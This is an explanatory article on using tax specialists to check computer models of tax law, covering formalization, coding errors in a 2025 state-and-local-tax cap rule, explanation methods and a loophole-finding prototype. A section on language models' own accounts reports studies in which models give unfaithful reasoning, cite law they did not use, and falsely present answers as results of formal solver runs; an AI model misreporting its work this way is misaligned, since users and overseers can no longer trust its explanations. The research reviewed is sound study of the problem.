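# Human tax specialists as a check on computer models of tax law that explain themselves poorly

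## How tax law is turned into a computer model

A tax-law model is a computer program that represents rules of tax legislation and applies them to facts about a taxpayer. Governments, software firms and researchers build such models to calculate what people owe, answer questions about the law, or look for loopholes in it. The most familiar are tax-preparation programs such as TurboTax, which fill in a return from the user's answers to a series of questions. About 72 million Americans relied on such software to file in 2020, according to *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025).

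Some of these models let a reader trace a result back to the law step by step, but others are opaque, meaning that the people who must rely on or contest their results cannot follow how the facts they entered led to the number that came out. A common proposal for opaque models is to have tax specialists (tax lawyers, accountants, tax officials and others with professional knowledge of tax) check the model while its makers design, code, test and update it. The quality of this checking, called build-time review here, is limited by what the specialists can examine, which varies greatly with where the model's rules came from.

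The work of translating a legal text into rules that a computer can execute goes by the name of formalization, and so does the finished translation. The law professor Sarah Lawsky (2020), in *Form as Formalization*, illustrates it with an imaginary tax code two sentences long: income includes income from any source, and taxable income is the excess, if any, of income over trade and business expenses. A form for that code needs three lines. The taxpayer enters income on line 1 and expenses on line 2, and line 3 is the difference, or zero if the difference is negative. As a formula:

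taxable income = max(0, income − expenses)

Even in this small case, the formula determines only what happens to the two inputs. Whoever fills in the lines must still decide what counts as income or as a business expense. In a later essay, *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, Lawsky (2024) describes this as a common way to handle an ambiguous term. For example, a program can take the amount of a gift as an input without defining a gift.

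### Four kinds of tax-law model

The rules in a tax-law model can be written as code by people or by a language model (an AI system trained on text), or a learning program can extract them from data or simulated cases. A language model can also answer each question directly, without separate rules. A commercial product may combine several of these methods, for instance a hand-written calculator with a learned component that helps users with unclear inputs, so these categories describe the parts of a product better than the whole.

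Hand-coded rules have been in commercial use since the mid-1980s, but they are expensive. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, cite Direct File, a filing system that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, took more than two years and $16 million to build. OpenTaxSolver, a free program with public source code, runs to more than 16,000 lines. Lawsky argues that TurboTax and its competitors encode the tax forms, which the IRS has already worked out from the law, rather than the statute itself. Her evidence is indirect but fairly strong. Firms could hardly have encoded the whole tax code on the computers of the 1980s, and they had no reason to, since their product is a completed form. Also, on January 2, 2019, before the IRS had released that season's form for casualty losses, TurboTax displayed a message that its casualty section was not ready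 yet. Lawsky tried repeatedly to get the companies to confirm her account, but they never did.

Anyone who reads code can inspect every rule in an open program, whereas the user of a commercial one sees the interview questions and the completed forms. The forms are useful because they show the intermediate lines and so serve as a trace, meaning a record of the rules and intermediate values by which the model reached its result. Opacity comes partly from trade secrecy and partly from the forms. A form's arithmetic can settle a question that the statute leaves open, and Lawsky points out that neither the form nor its instructions need indicate that the question existed. A form can also be wrong, although she found only one case of an error in a form's calculation. In 1982 a schedule to the estate tax return referred to line 34 instead of line 35. The error cut one taxpayer's credit from $104,350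 to $35,562, and a court later refused the larger refund. Software that follows the forms will reproduce such a mistake. Newer programming languages for legislation, such as Catala, let the code follow the statute itself, so the two are at least side by side.

When a language model writes the code, the finished program looks much the same, but the process is very different. Han and colleagues start from a tax form and its official instructions. Their system extracts every cell from the form, creates an empty function for each, and has a language model fill in the functions from the instructions. It then runs the program on reference returns completed by people, which serve as the correct answers. If a cell's value doesn't match, the language model rewrites that cell's function, and the system repeats the test until everything matches. The result is more than 10,000 lines in Lean, a language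 best known for checking mathematical proofs. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues divide the work among several language-model agents. TaxExpertAgent, which is a language model despite its name, turns IRS publications into a structured specification, other agents write and revise Python code, and another tests it.

A user can inspect machine-written code cell by cell, just as they can with human-written code. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues describe one error that anybody can catch this way. When asked to calculate tax from progressive brackets, a language model may apply the highest rate to the entire income. Under their figures, a single person with $20,000 owes 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the remaining $8,400, for a total of $2,168. The faulty rule charges 12% on the full $20,000, or $2,400, and the error is visible in a single line of code. Such programs are opaque because they are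 long and no programmer remembers why a line was written as it was. The same language model writes both the code and the explanatory comments, so a comment can repeat the code's mistake.

Rules that a program learns from data are harder to inspect. In what Lawsky calls the bottom-up approach, the builder feeds a program large amounts of data and lets it find patterns that predict outcomes, instead of deriving conclusions from the text of the law. By her account, the accounting firm Deloitte has described training computers this way to ask consumers relevant questions and respond to theirs. The data can also come from simulation, in which a program tries many invented transactions and keeps those that lower the tax. This method suits the search for loopholes, and researchers have built a prototype. A user can examine the training data, the inputs and outputs, and the error rate on new cases.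 But the rule itself is a large set of fitted numbers, and publishing them does not make it clear, because none of them corresponds to a section of the statute.

Tax poses a further difficulty because legislatures change the rules every year, so a model trained on old data learns old law. The federal cap on deducting state and local taxes was $10,000 from 2018, according to Thomson Reuters' *What OBBB means for your clients itemized deductions*, until Congress raised it to $40,000 in 2025, effective that same year. A model that had learned the cap from returns for 2018 to 2024 would have the wrong cap for 2025.

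A language model that answers tax questions directly perhaps gives the user the least to inspect. The user describes the facts and receives an amount, usually with several paragraphs of reasons and a reference to the relevant section. Han and colleagues tested models this way for comparison, and even with web search the best one completed only 66% of the test returns correctly, while the best generated program completed all of them correctly. These errors are a separate problem from the model's opacity, which arises because no fixed rule connects the question to the answer. The model generates its stated reasons by the same process as the rest of its text, and they may or may not match how it reached the amount. Lawsky contrasts this with formal code, which is deterministic, so an explanation generated from it can set out the steps the program actually took. A specialist who has checked a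 coded rule knows how it will treat the next taxpayer with the same facts, but cannot assume that a language model will repeat an answer they have checked.

### Audit risk scores are something else

Tax authorities also use computers to pick which returns to examine, and public arguments about opaque tax algorithms are often about these systems. An audit risk score estimates how likely a taxpayer is to have misstated something on a return, and it can be checked against the findings of past audits. A tax-law model represents legislation, so it has to be checked against the law itself.

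An unusually large deduction can give a lawful return a high score, and a return with a clear mistake of law can score low if it looks ordinary. A tax lawyer could not verify the score by reading the statute, because the score is not meant to follow from it. Verifying it requires a statistician and a file of audit results. Taxpayers sometimes see such a score in their own software. Lawsky mentions TurboTax's "audit meter", a gauge running from green to red that shows the user's possible risk of an audit, and she worries that green may suggest to some people that they have room to claim more favorable treatment. Although the meter is in the same program as the tax calculation, it does not show whether the calculation is right.

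### An example: the 2025 cap on deducting state and local taxes

US taxpayers who itemize may subtract certain expenses from their income, among them the taxes they pay to states and localities. For 2025 the cap on that deduction is $40,000. It falls by 30% of the taxpayer's modified adjusted gross income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. With M for modified adjusted gross income and T for the state and local taxes paid:

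cap = max($10,000, $40,000 − 0.30 × max(0, M − $500,000))

deduction = min(cap, T)

The cap depends on modified adjusted gross income. Adjusted gross income, a standard line on the federal return, is total income less certain adjustments, and it leaves out some money that the taxpayer earned. Section 911 of the tax code, as Counsel Stack's *26 U.S.C. § 911* reproduces it, lets qualifying people who live abroad elect to exclude their foreign earned income and a housing amount. The modified figure adds these sums back. On the worksheet in the IRS's *2025 Instructions for Schedule A (Form 1040)* (2025), the filer starts with adjusted gross income, adds excluded income from Puerto Rico, two amounts from the form for foreign earned income and one from the form for residents of American Samoa, and compares the total with $500,000.

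Han and colleagues print the code their system wrote for this rule as an example of its output. The code includes the $40,000, the 30%, the threshold and the floor. The comment above the formula describes the income figure as "MAGI (~AGI)", meaning that modified adjusted gross income is roughly adjusted gross income, and the formula then uses plain adjusted gross income. The two figures are the same for most people, but they differ for someone with excluded foreign earnings, such as a filer with $480,000 of adjusted gross income, $100,000 of excluded foreign earnings and $45,000 of state tax.

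| Step | IRS worksheet | Printed code |
|---|---|---|
| Income to compare with the threshold | $580,000 | $480,000 |
| Excess over $500,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| 30% of the excess | $24,000 | $0 |
| Cap | $16,000 | $40,000 |
| Deduction for $45,000 of state tax | $16,000 | $40,000 |

The code allows $24,000 too much. If the filer's marginal rate is 35%, the filer owes another $8,400 in tax, plus any interest and penalties.

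A set of test returns will miss this mistake unless it includes someone like a well-paid expatriate, because the code goes wrong only for filers who have excluded income, modified income above $500,000, and state taxes above the lawful cap. For a filer with adjusted gross income of $500,000 or less and at least $40,000 of state tax, the error is 30% of the amount by which modified income exceeds $500,000, up to a maximum of $30,000. If adjusted gross income alone reaches $600,000, there is no error, because the code's cap and the lawful cap are both at the floor.

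A trace would not reveal the problem to the filer either. It would show income of $480,000, a threshold of $500,000, no reduction and a cap of $40,000. Each step is arithmetically correct, and $40,000 is the figure newspapers print as the cap. The filer would have to know that the first step should use a different income figure. A tax specialist who read the comment with the tilde would probably question it at once, but a learned model would have no such comment. A language model's direct answer might include the reasonable-sounding explanation that income below $500,000 leaves the full cap available, and the same model might get it right the next time someone asked.

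The same few lines contain a second departure from the IRS worksheet, which is less clearly an error. Married people who file separately get half the cap and half the threshold. The code halves the $40,000 first and then subtracts 30% of the excess. The worksheet starts from the full $40,000, subtracts 30% of the excess over $250,000, and halves what is left. For a separate filer with $300,000 of income and no exclusions, the code gives a cap of $5,000 and the worksheet gives $12,500. Thomson Reuters agrees with the code, stating that the phase-down is complete at $300,000 for such filers. A programmer therefore has to choose between a professional publisher's order of operations and the tax authority's. Lawsky lists the order of calculations among the things that tax statutes accidentally leave unclear. Only the wording of the statute can settle the question, because IRS instructions do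 not have the force of law.

People writing in plain English have trouble with this rule as well. The TaxSlayer Pro help page *2025 One Big Beautiful Bill Act Increase in SALT Deduction* also states the threshold as plain adjusted gross income, and it gives the reduction as $50 for each $1,000, which is 5% rather than 30%. On that description, someone with $580,000 of income and no exclusions would have a cap of $36,000, when the correct cap is $16,000. The firm sells tax software to preparers, and the software may well calculate properly despite the errors in the help text. A help page from OLT, a competitor, does add the excluded amounts back. The IRS also had to make a correction. Its notice *Changes to the State and Local Tax Deduction Worksheet* announces a revised worksheet for Form 1041, the return for estates and trusts, because the earlier version could miscalculate the deduction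 for some filers above $500,000. Those who had already filed were to amend their returns if the revised worksheet gave them a higher deduction.

### The argument for requiring specialists

Anyone who wants to make specialists compulsory has to get from cases like this one to a general rule. The route has six steps.

1. Coding tax law involves legal choices, and these can be wrong. Which income figure to compare with $500,000 is such a choice, and so is the point at which to halve the cap.

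2. Weak explanations hide wrong choices. The filer who sees a deduction of $40,000 has no reason to suspect that the program used the wrong income.

3. Specialists who check the model can find the wrong choices. It is not enough that a good tax lawyer would recognize the error once somebody pointed to it. The lawyer has to come across it among thousands of lines that are mostly right.

4. Nothing cheaper does this as well. Developers can compare a program with completed returns, or have a second program look for inconsistencies, and the claim is that such methods miss errors that specialists would catch.

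5. Finding the wrong choices makes up for what the explanations lack. This is the step from a correct model to an adequate one, and it needs an argument of its own: a filer who receives the correct $16,000 without reasons still cannot tell it from a mistake.

6. So specialists should be required wherever a tax-law model explains its results poorly.

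## What counts as explaining a tax-law model's result

Step 2 of the argument is that weak explanations hide wrong choices. Whether that is true depends on what "explanation" means, and people who build and criticize tax-law models use the word in at least four senses. A model can give a good explanation in one sense and none in another.

Suppose a country exempts dividends from tax when the company receiving them holds at least 10% of the shares for two years. A company owns 12% of a subsidiary and receives a dividend 20 months after buying the shares. A tax-law model classifies the dividend as taxable, and the company asks why.

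| What the company might get | What it could look like here |
|---|---|
| Trace | Holding 12%, at least 10%: yes. Held 20 months, at least 24: no. Exemption: no. |
| Ranking of influential inputs | Length of holding −0.6; size of holding +0.2; subsidiary's country +0.1 |
| Simplified stand-in | "Held under two years: refuse. Otherwise: allow." Matches the model in 96 of 100 test cases. |
| Language model's own account | A paragraph stating that the exemption fails because the company has not yet held the shares for two years |
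| Legal justification | The provision that sets the condition, what it means, the evidence for the purchase date, and why no exception applies |

The trace is the step-by-step record familiar from tax forms. A ranking of influential inputs gives each fact a score for how far, and in which direction, it pushed the result. A simplified stand-in is a small, readable model fitted to the answers of a large, unreadable one. A language model's own account is text the model generates about its reasoning, before or after the answer. All four are about the program, whereas a legal justification is about the law and the facts, and could read the same if an official had done the calculation by hand.

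### From explanation to justification

Kuźniacki, Almada and colleagues (2022), in *Towards eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Tax Law*, argue that a tax authority has to turn a technical account of how its system works into an explanation for the taxpayer. The technical account comes from techniques that engineers mostly developed for their own purposes, such as finding bugs and comparing models. The explanation must cover how the system arrived at its result, how much that result counted in the final decision, and whether it is consistent with the law.

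This takes work because a model can be accurate for reasons that no lawyer would accept. A learned model might classify our company as ineligible for the exemption because firms in its industry usually sell their shares early. That result could be correct, and the ranking could accurately put the industry at the top, but no statute makes the industry a condition. Kuźniacki and colleagues point out that legal theory has long recognized this problem in human judges. What prompts a judge to favor one side is separate from whether there are good reasons to do so.

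They also hold that an authority cannot justify a decision if it follows the recommendation of a system nobody can explain. That seems too strong for simple cases. An official who distrusts the refusal can open the statute, count the months and write a complete justification without knowing how the program works. The claim is more convincing where the law leaves the official a choice, as with general anti-abuse clauses, which require the authority to judge whether an arrangement amounts to tax avoidance. The stated reasons must then be the real ones. If a program's output was decisive, reasons the official put together afterwards could be legally sound and still misrepresent the decision. Kuźniacki and colleagues accept that the amount of explanation required varies in this way. For an exemption that depends on holding 10% of the shares for two years, the authority need only state whether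 the taxpayer met the conditions, whereas an anti-abuse decision requires a meticulous account.

### A faithful trace can follow a wrong rule

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly describes how the model reached its result, and plausible when it seems reasonable to a reader. A trace from a hand-coded program is about as faithful as explanations get. But suppose the statute lets a company complete the two-year holding period after the dividend is paid, as long as it keeps the shares, while the program requires the two years to be complete on the day of payment. The trace in the table would then accurately record what the program did, but the refusal would be wrong. The code for the 2025 deduction cap also misapplied the law, because it compared the wrong income figure with the threshold.

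The trace is still useful because it shows the 20 months and the 24 months side by side, so a reader who knows the statute can object, but it looks like proof to anyone who doesn't know the statute.

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with contracts. They had five language models translate clauses from non-disclosure agreements into formal logic, then passed the formulas to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If the clause and the opposite of a claim cannot both be true, the claim follows from the clause. Z3 reasons reliably from the formulas it receives, but these were often wrong or incomplete. Accuracy with Z3 ranged from 42% to 75% depending on the language model, compared with 48% for always giving the most common answer.

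Some of the difficulty comes from legal language. One clause lets a recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Most readers would probably infer that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Strictly, that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When Wang and colleagues relabeled a collection of such examples by the strict standard, 71 moved from "follows" to "undetermined". Even annotators with training in formal reasoning agreed on only 81% of the labels. People who code tax law fill gaps like these all the time. Their assumptions don't show up in a trace, because the program never carries them out as steps.

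So step 2 is true, but it is only half of what the argument needs. Weak explanations do hide wrong choices, but even good ones reveal them only to a reader who already knows what the rule should be. This supports using specialists, but it also weakens step 6, which would require them only where a model explains its results poorly. A model with an excellent trace can also have a wrong rule.

### Rankings and stand-ins

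A learned model has no coded rule to trace, so its builders usually explain its results by ranking the facts or using a simpler stand-in model. Two methods are especially common. LIME makes many small changes to the facts of a case, records how the model's answers change, and fits a simple formula that holds only for similar cases. The formula's weights rank the facts. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. It adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average effect on the output.

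The dividend exemption shows what such a ranking leaves out. Suppose a company that meets both conditions is compared with one that meets neither. If the law requires both, adding the size of the holding first changes nothing, and adding its length then secures the exemption, so length gets all the credit. In the opposite order, size gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each condition scores one half. This company's scores would be the same under a different law that exempted half the dividend for each condition met. But another company that has held 12% for 20 months would get no exemption under the first law and half under the second. A lawyer needs to know which law the model is applying, and the ranking doesn't show this.

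Researchers can test whether a ranking of words is faithful to the model. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes two measures for models that sort legal documents. One tests whether the highest-scoring words are enough to reproduce the prediction, and the other tests whether all the words that matter received high scores. Passing both would establish that the ranking shows which words the model relied on, but the model could still be wrong about the law.

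A project with the Buenos Aires tax authority compared several of these methods with what lawyers expect of an explanation. The project's model was a prototype fraud detector, not a model of tax law, so it serves here as a contrast. The authority supplied 6,465 cases, each described by nine facts, such as whether the taxpayer had claimed excess deductions. The researchers used these to generate 1,300 artificial cases, trained several kinds of model on them and produced explanations with LIME, SHAP and other techniques. The lawyers on the team found the raw output incomprehensible, even for models that computer scientists consider readable, so their technical colleagues had to write a plain description to go with each one.

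Two of the lawyers then graded every method on whether a taxpayer could understand it without expert help and whether it would help the taxpayer contest the result. A short list of learned if-then rules did best overall. LIME did better than the other methods for explaining unreadable models, but the team did not consider it good enough for direct use in tax decisions. Counterfactuals, which describe a change in the facts that would have reversed the result, varied in quality. One clearly showed that the detector would not have flagged the case without the excess deductions. In another, the result flipped when the entry for labor costs relative to sales changed from "no" to "missing", which it's hard to see a taxpayer being able to use. The team also derived a decision tree from a neural network as a stand-in. The full tree was too large to follow, and a single branch could mislead because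 other branches led to the same verdict.

Two members of the project gave these grades, and they had to imagine the taxpayer's point of view. They did not grade faithfulness. But the lawyers' trouble with the raw output is still significant, because they had chosen to work on explainable AI and could consult the engineers.

Many cases in the fraud data also matched on every recorded fact and differed only in whether the authority had found fraud, so no explanation built from those facts could tell the honest taxpayer from the dishonest one. Tax law is different, because two taxpayers with the same legally relevant facts should owe the same tax. If a model gives them different amounts, a lawyer can look for the error.

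### A loophole finder with a rule that lawyers may not be able to read

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a prototype that combines traceable rules, a learned rule and a stand-in. They tried it on the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinational companies used to avoid billions of dollars in tax from roughly 2000 to 2020. At its core, an Irish company run from Bermuda licenses a patent to a Dutch company, which sublicenses it to the companies that earn the money.

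The simulation starts with an American parent company that owns a technology patent. The group can then found a subsidiary, license the patent, or transfer it to another company in the group. The researchers wrote the conditions for each move as logical rules and labeled each rule with the law behind it. The labels matter because the same move has different consequences in different legal traditions. In the European tradition, a company's location is where it operates, while in the British tradition, where its managers run it from matters more.

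A company that owns or licenses the patent earns a fixed revenue in its country: $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. A licensor can take 90% of its licensee's revenue, so the Dutch company can take $270 million of the $300 million earned in Germany, and the Irish company can take $243 million of that. Each company then files a tax return and chooses the largest reduction it qualifies for, again citing the law. A plan's score is the group's profit after tax, minus the cost of setting up the structure.

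A search program explores these plans, 1,000 states at a time over some fifty rounds, and keeps average plans as well as profitable ones for contrast. The researchers then compare the plans that earn revenue in all four countries. These bring in the same $1.13 billion before tax, but their profits drop in sharp steps from one group to the next. Neutral tax rules would leave the profits nearly equal. Plans in the most profitable group use two Dutch provisions about 2.9 times each on average, against 0.2 times in the next group, which points to the Dutch half of the scheme. British-style incorporation is also more common in the top group, but the researchers consider this too weak to identify the Irish half.

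A tax lawyer could follow everything up to this point, since each plan is a list of moves and reductions with the law attached. The method becomes opaque at the next step. The researchers marked every plan above a certain profit as avoidance and all the others as compliant. They gave both sets to a learning program called PyGol, which searched for combinations of up to seven conditions that cover the avoidance plans and exclude the compliant ones. The conditions concern who owns the patent, who rents it from whom, and where each company's managers are.

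Fratrič and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.981 for the learned rule, a precision of 0.833, a specificity of 0.670 and a sensitivity of 0.994. Precision is the share of flagged plans that really were in the avoidance set. Sensitivity is the share of that set which the rule caught, and specificity is the share of the other plans that it correctly left alone. The last two labels seem to have changed places. The paper also gives an F1 score of 0.743, and F1 combines precision P with sensitivity S:

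F1 = 2PS / (P + S) = 2 × 0.833 × 0.670 / (0.833 + 0.670) = 0.743

With a sensitivity of 0.994, the result would be 0.906. On the corrected reading, the rule misses a third of the avoidance plans. The figures also imply that only about 4% of all plans counted as avoidance. The accuracy of 0.981 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a rule that never flagged anything would be right about 96% of the time.

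The researchers warn that a legal expert may find the learned rules hard to interpret, because the scheme can get lost in the complexity of the output. They therefore weighted each term in the rules by how well its rule performed, and drew the ten heaviest connections as a diagram. Anyone who has read about the Double Irish will recognize the diagram, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda rents the patent to a Dutch company, which rents it to three others.

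The diagram is a simplified stand-in for the full rule, and a good one for its purpose. But the reported scores are for the full rule, and nobody measured how well the ten connections would do by themselves. The scheme was also easy to recognize because it was already famous. A lawyer faced with a diagram of an unknown scheme would have to work out from the underlying laws whether it was a loophole, an intended incentive or a coding mistake. The learned rule also contains nothing like a legal judgment. "Avoidance" meant profit above a threshold, so the rule describes profitable structures, whether or not they abuse the law.

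Fratrič and colleagues are cautious about acting on the output. Their rule comes from a limited sample of plans under one reading of the law, and both can introduce errors. They advise restricting only the most severe cases. They propose no changes to specific laws because they believe the final decision belongs to a human policy-maker. They do hope to add a language model later that drafts reforms.

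Language models have begun to find tax strategies on their own. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) report that a language model came up with an apparently novel strategy. A lawyer can read such a strategy without a diagram because it is written in ordinary prose.

### A language model's own account of its reasoning

A readable explanation can still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. When asked for 36 + 59, the model Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough estimate of the sum with stored patterns for adding digits. When asked how it had done so, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* to argue that a chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes on the way to an answer, is not enough to explain that answer.

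The schoolbook method justifies the answer 95, even though the model didn't use it. The same can happen with tax. If a language model sets out the right provision, applies it correctly to the facts and arrives at the right amount, the taxpayer has a sound justification even if the model actually used a shortcut. But that justification gives no assurance about the next case, where the shortcut may give a different answer from the provision.

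Barez and colleagues set out conditions for a faithful account. Changing a stated step should be able to change the answer, the answer should come from the stated steps, and the account should include every important cause. They also want the steps to be logically and legally correct, but don't strictly require it, because a model can reason badly. If a language model bases its answer on the mistaken premise that the two years must be over on the day of the dividend, and its account includes that premise, the account is faithful but legally wrong.

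Much of the evidence against these accounts comes from tests that put a hint in the question. Two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint in only about 25% and 39% of cases, even though it had often changed their answers. Newer work is more mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison found models trained to reason at length substantially more faithful than models without that training. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model may need it for a long tax calculation, but probably doesn't for a familiar yes-or-no question about deductibility.

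A more lawyerly test is whether the answer depends on the law that the model cites. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, gave seven openly available models the facts of a case and asked, for instance, whether a state had violated the right to private life, and then whether the same facts violated the ban on torture. The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers, but their verdicts changed with the authority in 30% to 77% of the European human rights and US Supreme Court cases.

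Two different laws can lead to the same verdict, so a fairer comparison uses only cases where the right answers differ. The researchers' set of contracts included twelve such cases for each model, and the verdict changed in 50% to 67% of them. This doesn't measure exactly how often the model used the clause, because a model that gave the same answer both times must have got one wrong, perhaps through ordinary error rather than by ignoring the clause. The samples are also small, and the models are well behind the best commercial ones. The study is good evidence that a correct citation proves little about how a model reached its answer, but how often the leading systems cite law they haven't used is still unknown.

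Models also produce false reports of work with formal tools. In another part of their experiment, Wang and colleagues asked the language models to classify the formulas as the solver would. The models' output often presented results as the product of formal reasoning that the models had not carried out. All five scored higher this way than with the real solver, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the invented procedure. A developer can prevent such false reports by having a separate program run the calculation and keep the log, which gives the user a real trace, though it has the same limits as any other trace.

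The best case for language models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. Other language models served as observers and made each prediction with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

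gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 0.09 of the 0.30 error rate, a gain of 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to their own workings.

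On the other hand, between about 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A legal reason has to apply consistently to similar cases. If an authority tells one company that it needs two years of ownership, a competitor in the same position is entitled to expect the same condition.

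None of these tests used tax law. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model's answers and explanations can both vary from run to run. An explanation that was faithful in one run may therefore not describe how the model handles the same return in another.

### What different readers need

According to Kuźniacki and colleagues, a taxpayer who wants to contest a result needs to know only why the system reached this outcome rather than another, and whether anything unfair or discriminatory played a part. For the company with the dividend, the answer would be that four more months of ownership would have secured the exemption. But this answer assumes that the model's rule is correct. If the statute lets the company complete the two years of ownership later, advice to wait four months next time is useless. The company needs the provision itself, so that it or its adviser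 can argue that the model's rule is wrong.

A court has to give its own reasons, so Kuźniacki and colleagues would let it see more than the taxpayer sees, including the data behind a learned model and the weight of each input, probably with an expert witness to interpret them. The court may also need to know how the model behaves across many cases. Judges can often manage with less for a coded calculation, since they can read the statute and redo the sum. Judges are worst off when the tax authority bases its decision on a secret score. As of 2022, Polish authorities could block a firm's bank account based on a risk indicator whose algorithm they did not disclose even in litigation.

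Officials who apply a model, or answer calls about it, need the reasons for a single result in a form they can pass on. The specialists who build it need to see all the rules and how they connect. The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration has tried to serve both groups with one system. Its experts write tax rules in Regelspraak, a restricted language that lawyers can read and computers can execute. Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues added an explanation tool to the program that calculates interest on tax assessments (*Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain*, 2023). The tool stores the rules, variables and links between them as a network, and users choose from prepared questions.

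A member of the legal support staff can ask the tool why a taxpayer has to pay interest. The tool returns the rule that applied, with a link to the law, and the conditions that the case met, such as a payment date that had passed with at least one payment overdue. A drawing shows how the rule and conditions led to the result. A model expert asks different questions, such as whether the program can produce all its outputs. If no rule supplies the start and end dates of the interest period, the tool lists those dates as missing.

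However, the tool cannot recalculate anything, so support staff can't use it to answer "what if I had paid a month earlier?" or "why not a smaller amount?" Kuźniacki and colleagues think taxpayers need answers to questions like the second. For the same reason, model experts can't use the tool to find conditions that contradict each other. Zuurmond and colleagues demonstrated what the tool can produce, but did not measure whether it helped staff or taxpayers understand decisions better.

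The checks it does offer model experts are structural. They establish that the program uses every variable, that each one receives a value, and that a path leads from the inputs to the result. The faulty dividend rule would pass them all, since it uses the purchase date and the payment date, computes 20 months and returns a clear answer. The link to the law wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because whoever writes a rule also enters its source, and the link would lead to the right provision. To find the mistake, somebody has to follow that link, read the provision and notice that it allows the company to complete the two years afterwards.

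## Ways of involving tax specialists when a model is built

Proposals for opaque tax-law models usually call for a tax specialist "in the loop" to compare the code with the law. People use that phrase both for a lawyer who spends fifty hours beside a programmer and for an official who glances at a result before a letter goes out.

These arrangements differ in when the specialist acts, what they can see, and whether they can block the model's release. A specialist is fully in the loop if they act before a version of the model goes into use, can see its rules in a form they can compare with the law, and can hold that version back until someone resolves their objections. The definition has to refer to versions because tax law changes every year, so a specialist's approval of the 2025 rules does not cover those for 2026.

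*The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) gives a reason for letting specialists see a model's rules rather than only check some of its results. Some laws only set conditions that a result must meet. For example, an employer may choose staff however it likes as long as it doesn't discriminate, so an outsider can check the pattern of hiring without knowing how the employer chose. Income tax law, however, prescribes the steps from the figures on a return to the amount due. Merigoux, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, concludes that people who check a program that applies such law need to look inside it.

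### Checking the model and checking a single result

The French tax authority uses AI to detect undeclared swimming pools and verandas, and always includes a human in the loop, according to International Tax Review's *French tax authority leads way in AI adoption* (2026). Presumably someone confirms each detection before the authority taxes the owner. This is case-time review, in which a person checks a single result before or after it affects a taxpayer. The detector is also not a model of tax law, since an official would check its output against the property rather than a statute.

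Specialists who review a program before release and officials who review individual returns can correct different errors. Take the code that used the wrong income figure for the 2025 deduction cap. A specialist who corrects that line before release corrects it for every filer. An official who later notices that one expatriate's deduction is $24,000 too high can correct that return, but the next expatriate will get the same wrong cap unless the official tells the builders and they fix the code. But only the official has a real taxpayer's facts. If the program takes the amount of a gift as an input, the official can ask whether the payment was a gift at all.

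### From choosing the sources to updating the rules

A specialist's first task is to choose the legal sources. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their main home exclude some of the profit from their income if they owned and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A programmer with only the statute would have to guess how many days make up two years. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) point out in *Catala* that a regulation treats a year as 365 days here, so their code tests for 730. The choice of sources also determines what testers will count as an error. If a team builds its program from a tax form, the testers will compare the program with the form.

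The specialist may then write a specification, a document in ordinary language that sets out what the program must do. This is the place to settle ambiguities before anyone writes code. But the specialist won't find out how the programmers interpreted the document without some later role. A specialist who sits beside the programmer during the coding can see how the programmer interprets the rules, and can answer questions that the author of a specification would never have thought of.

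Tax specialists can also write test cases, each describing a real or invented taxpayer and giving the correct result. The team then checks whether the program produces that result. Merigoux thinks writing test cases comes naturally to lawyers, who spend much of their time working out how a court would decide a given set of facts. But the work is laborious, because the lawyer has to calculate each answer by hand and guess where the program might go wrong, usually without having seen it. The French income tax program has several thousand input variables, and even twenty yes-or-no inputs would allow 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, though many would make no legal difference.

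Merigoux therefore recommends that lawyers and programmers also review the code together. The reader goes through the rules and imagines facts that could make them give wrong results, which often leads to new test cases. His slides, *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022), show the two-year condition of section 121 above simplified code that requires more than two years, where the statute requires two years or more. Under that code, someone who had owned the house for exactly two years would lose the exclusion. A lawyer who compares the two lines has a fair chance of noticing the error. The full version, a few slides later, states the condition correctly.

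Signing off means approving the model for use. It is the only task that by definition includes the power to block a release, although an organization can give test cases the same effect by refusing to release a program that fails any of them.

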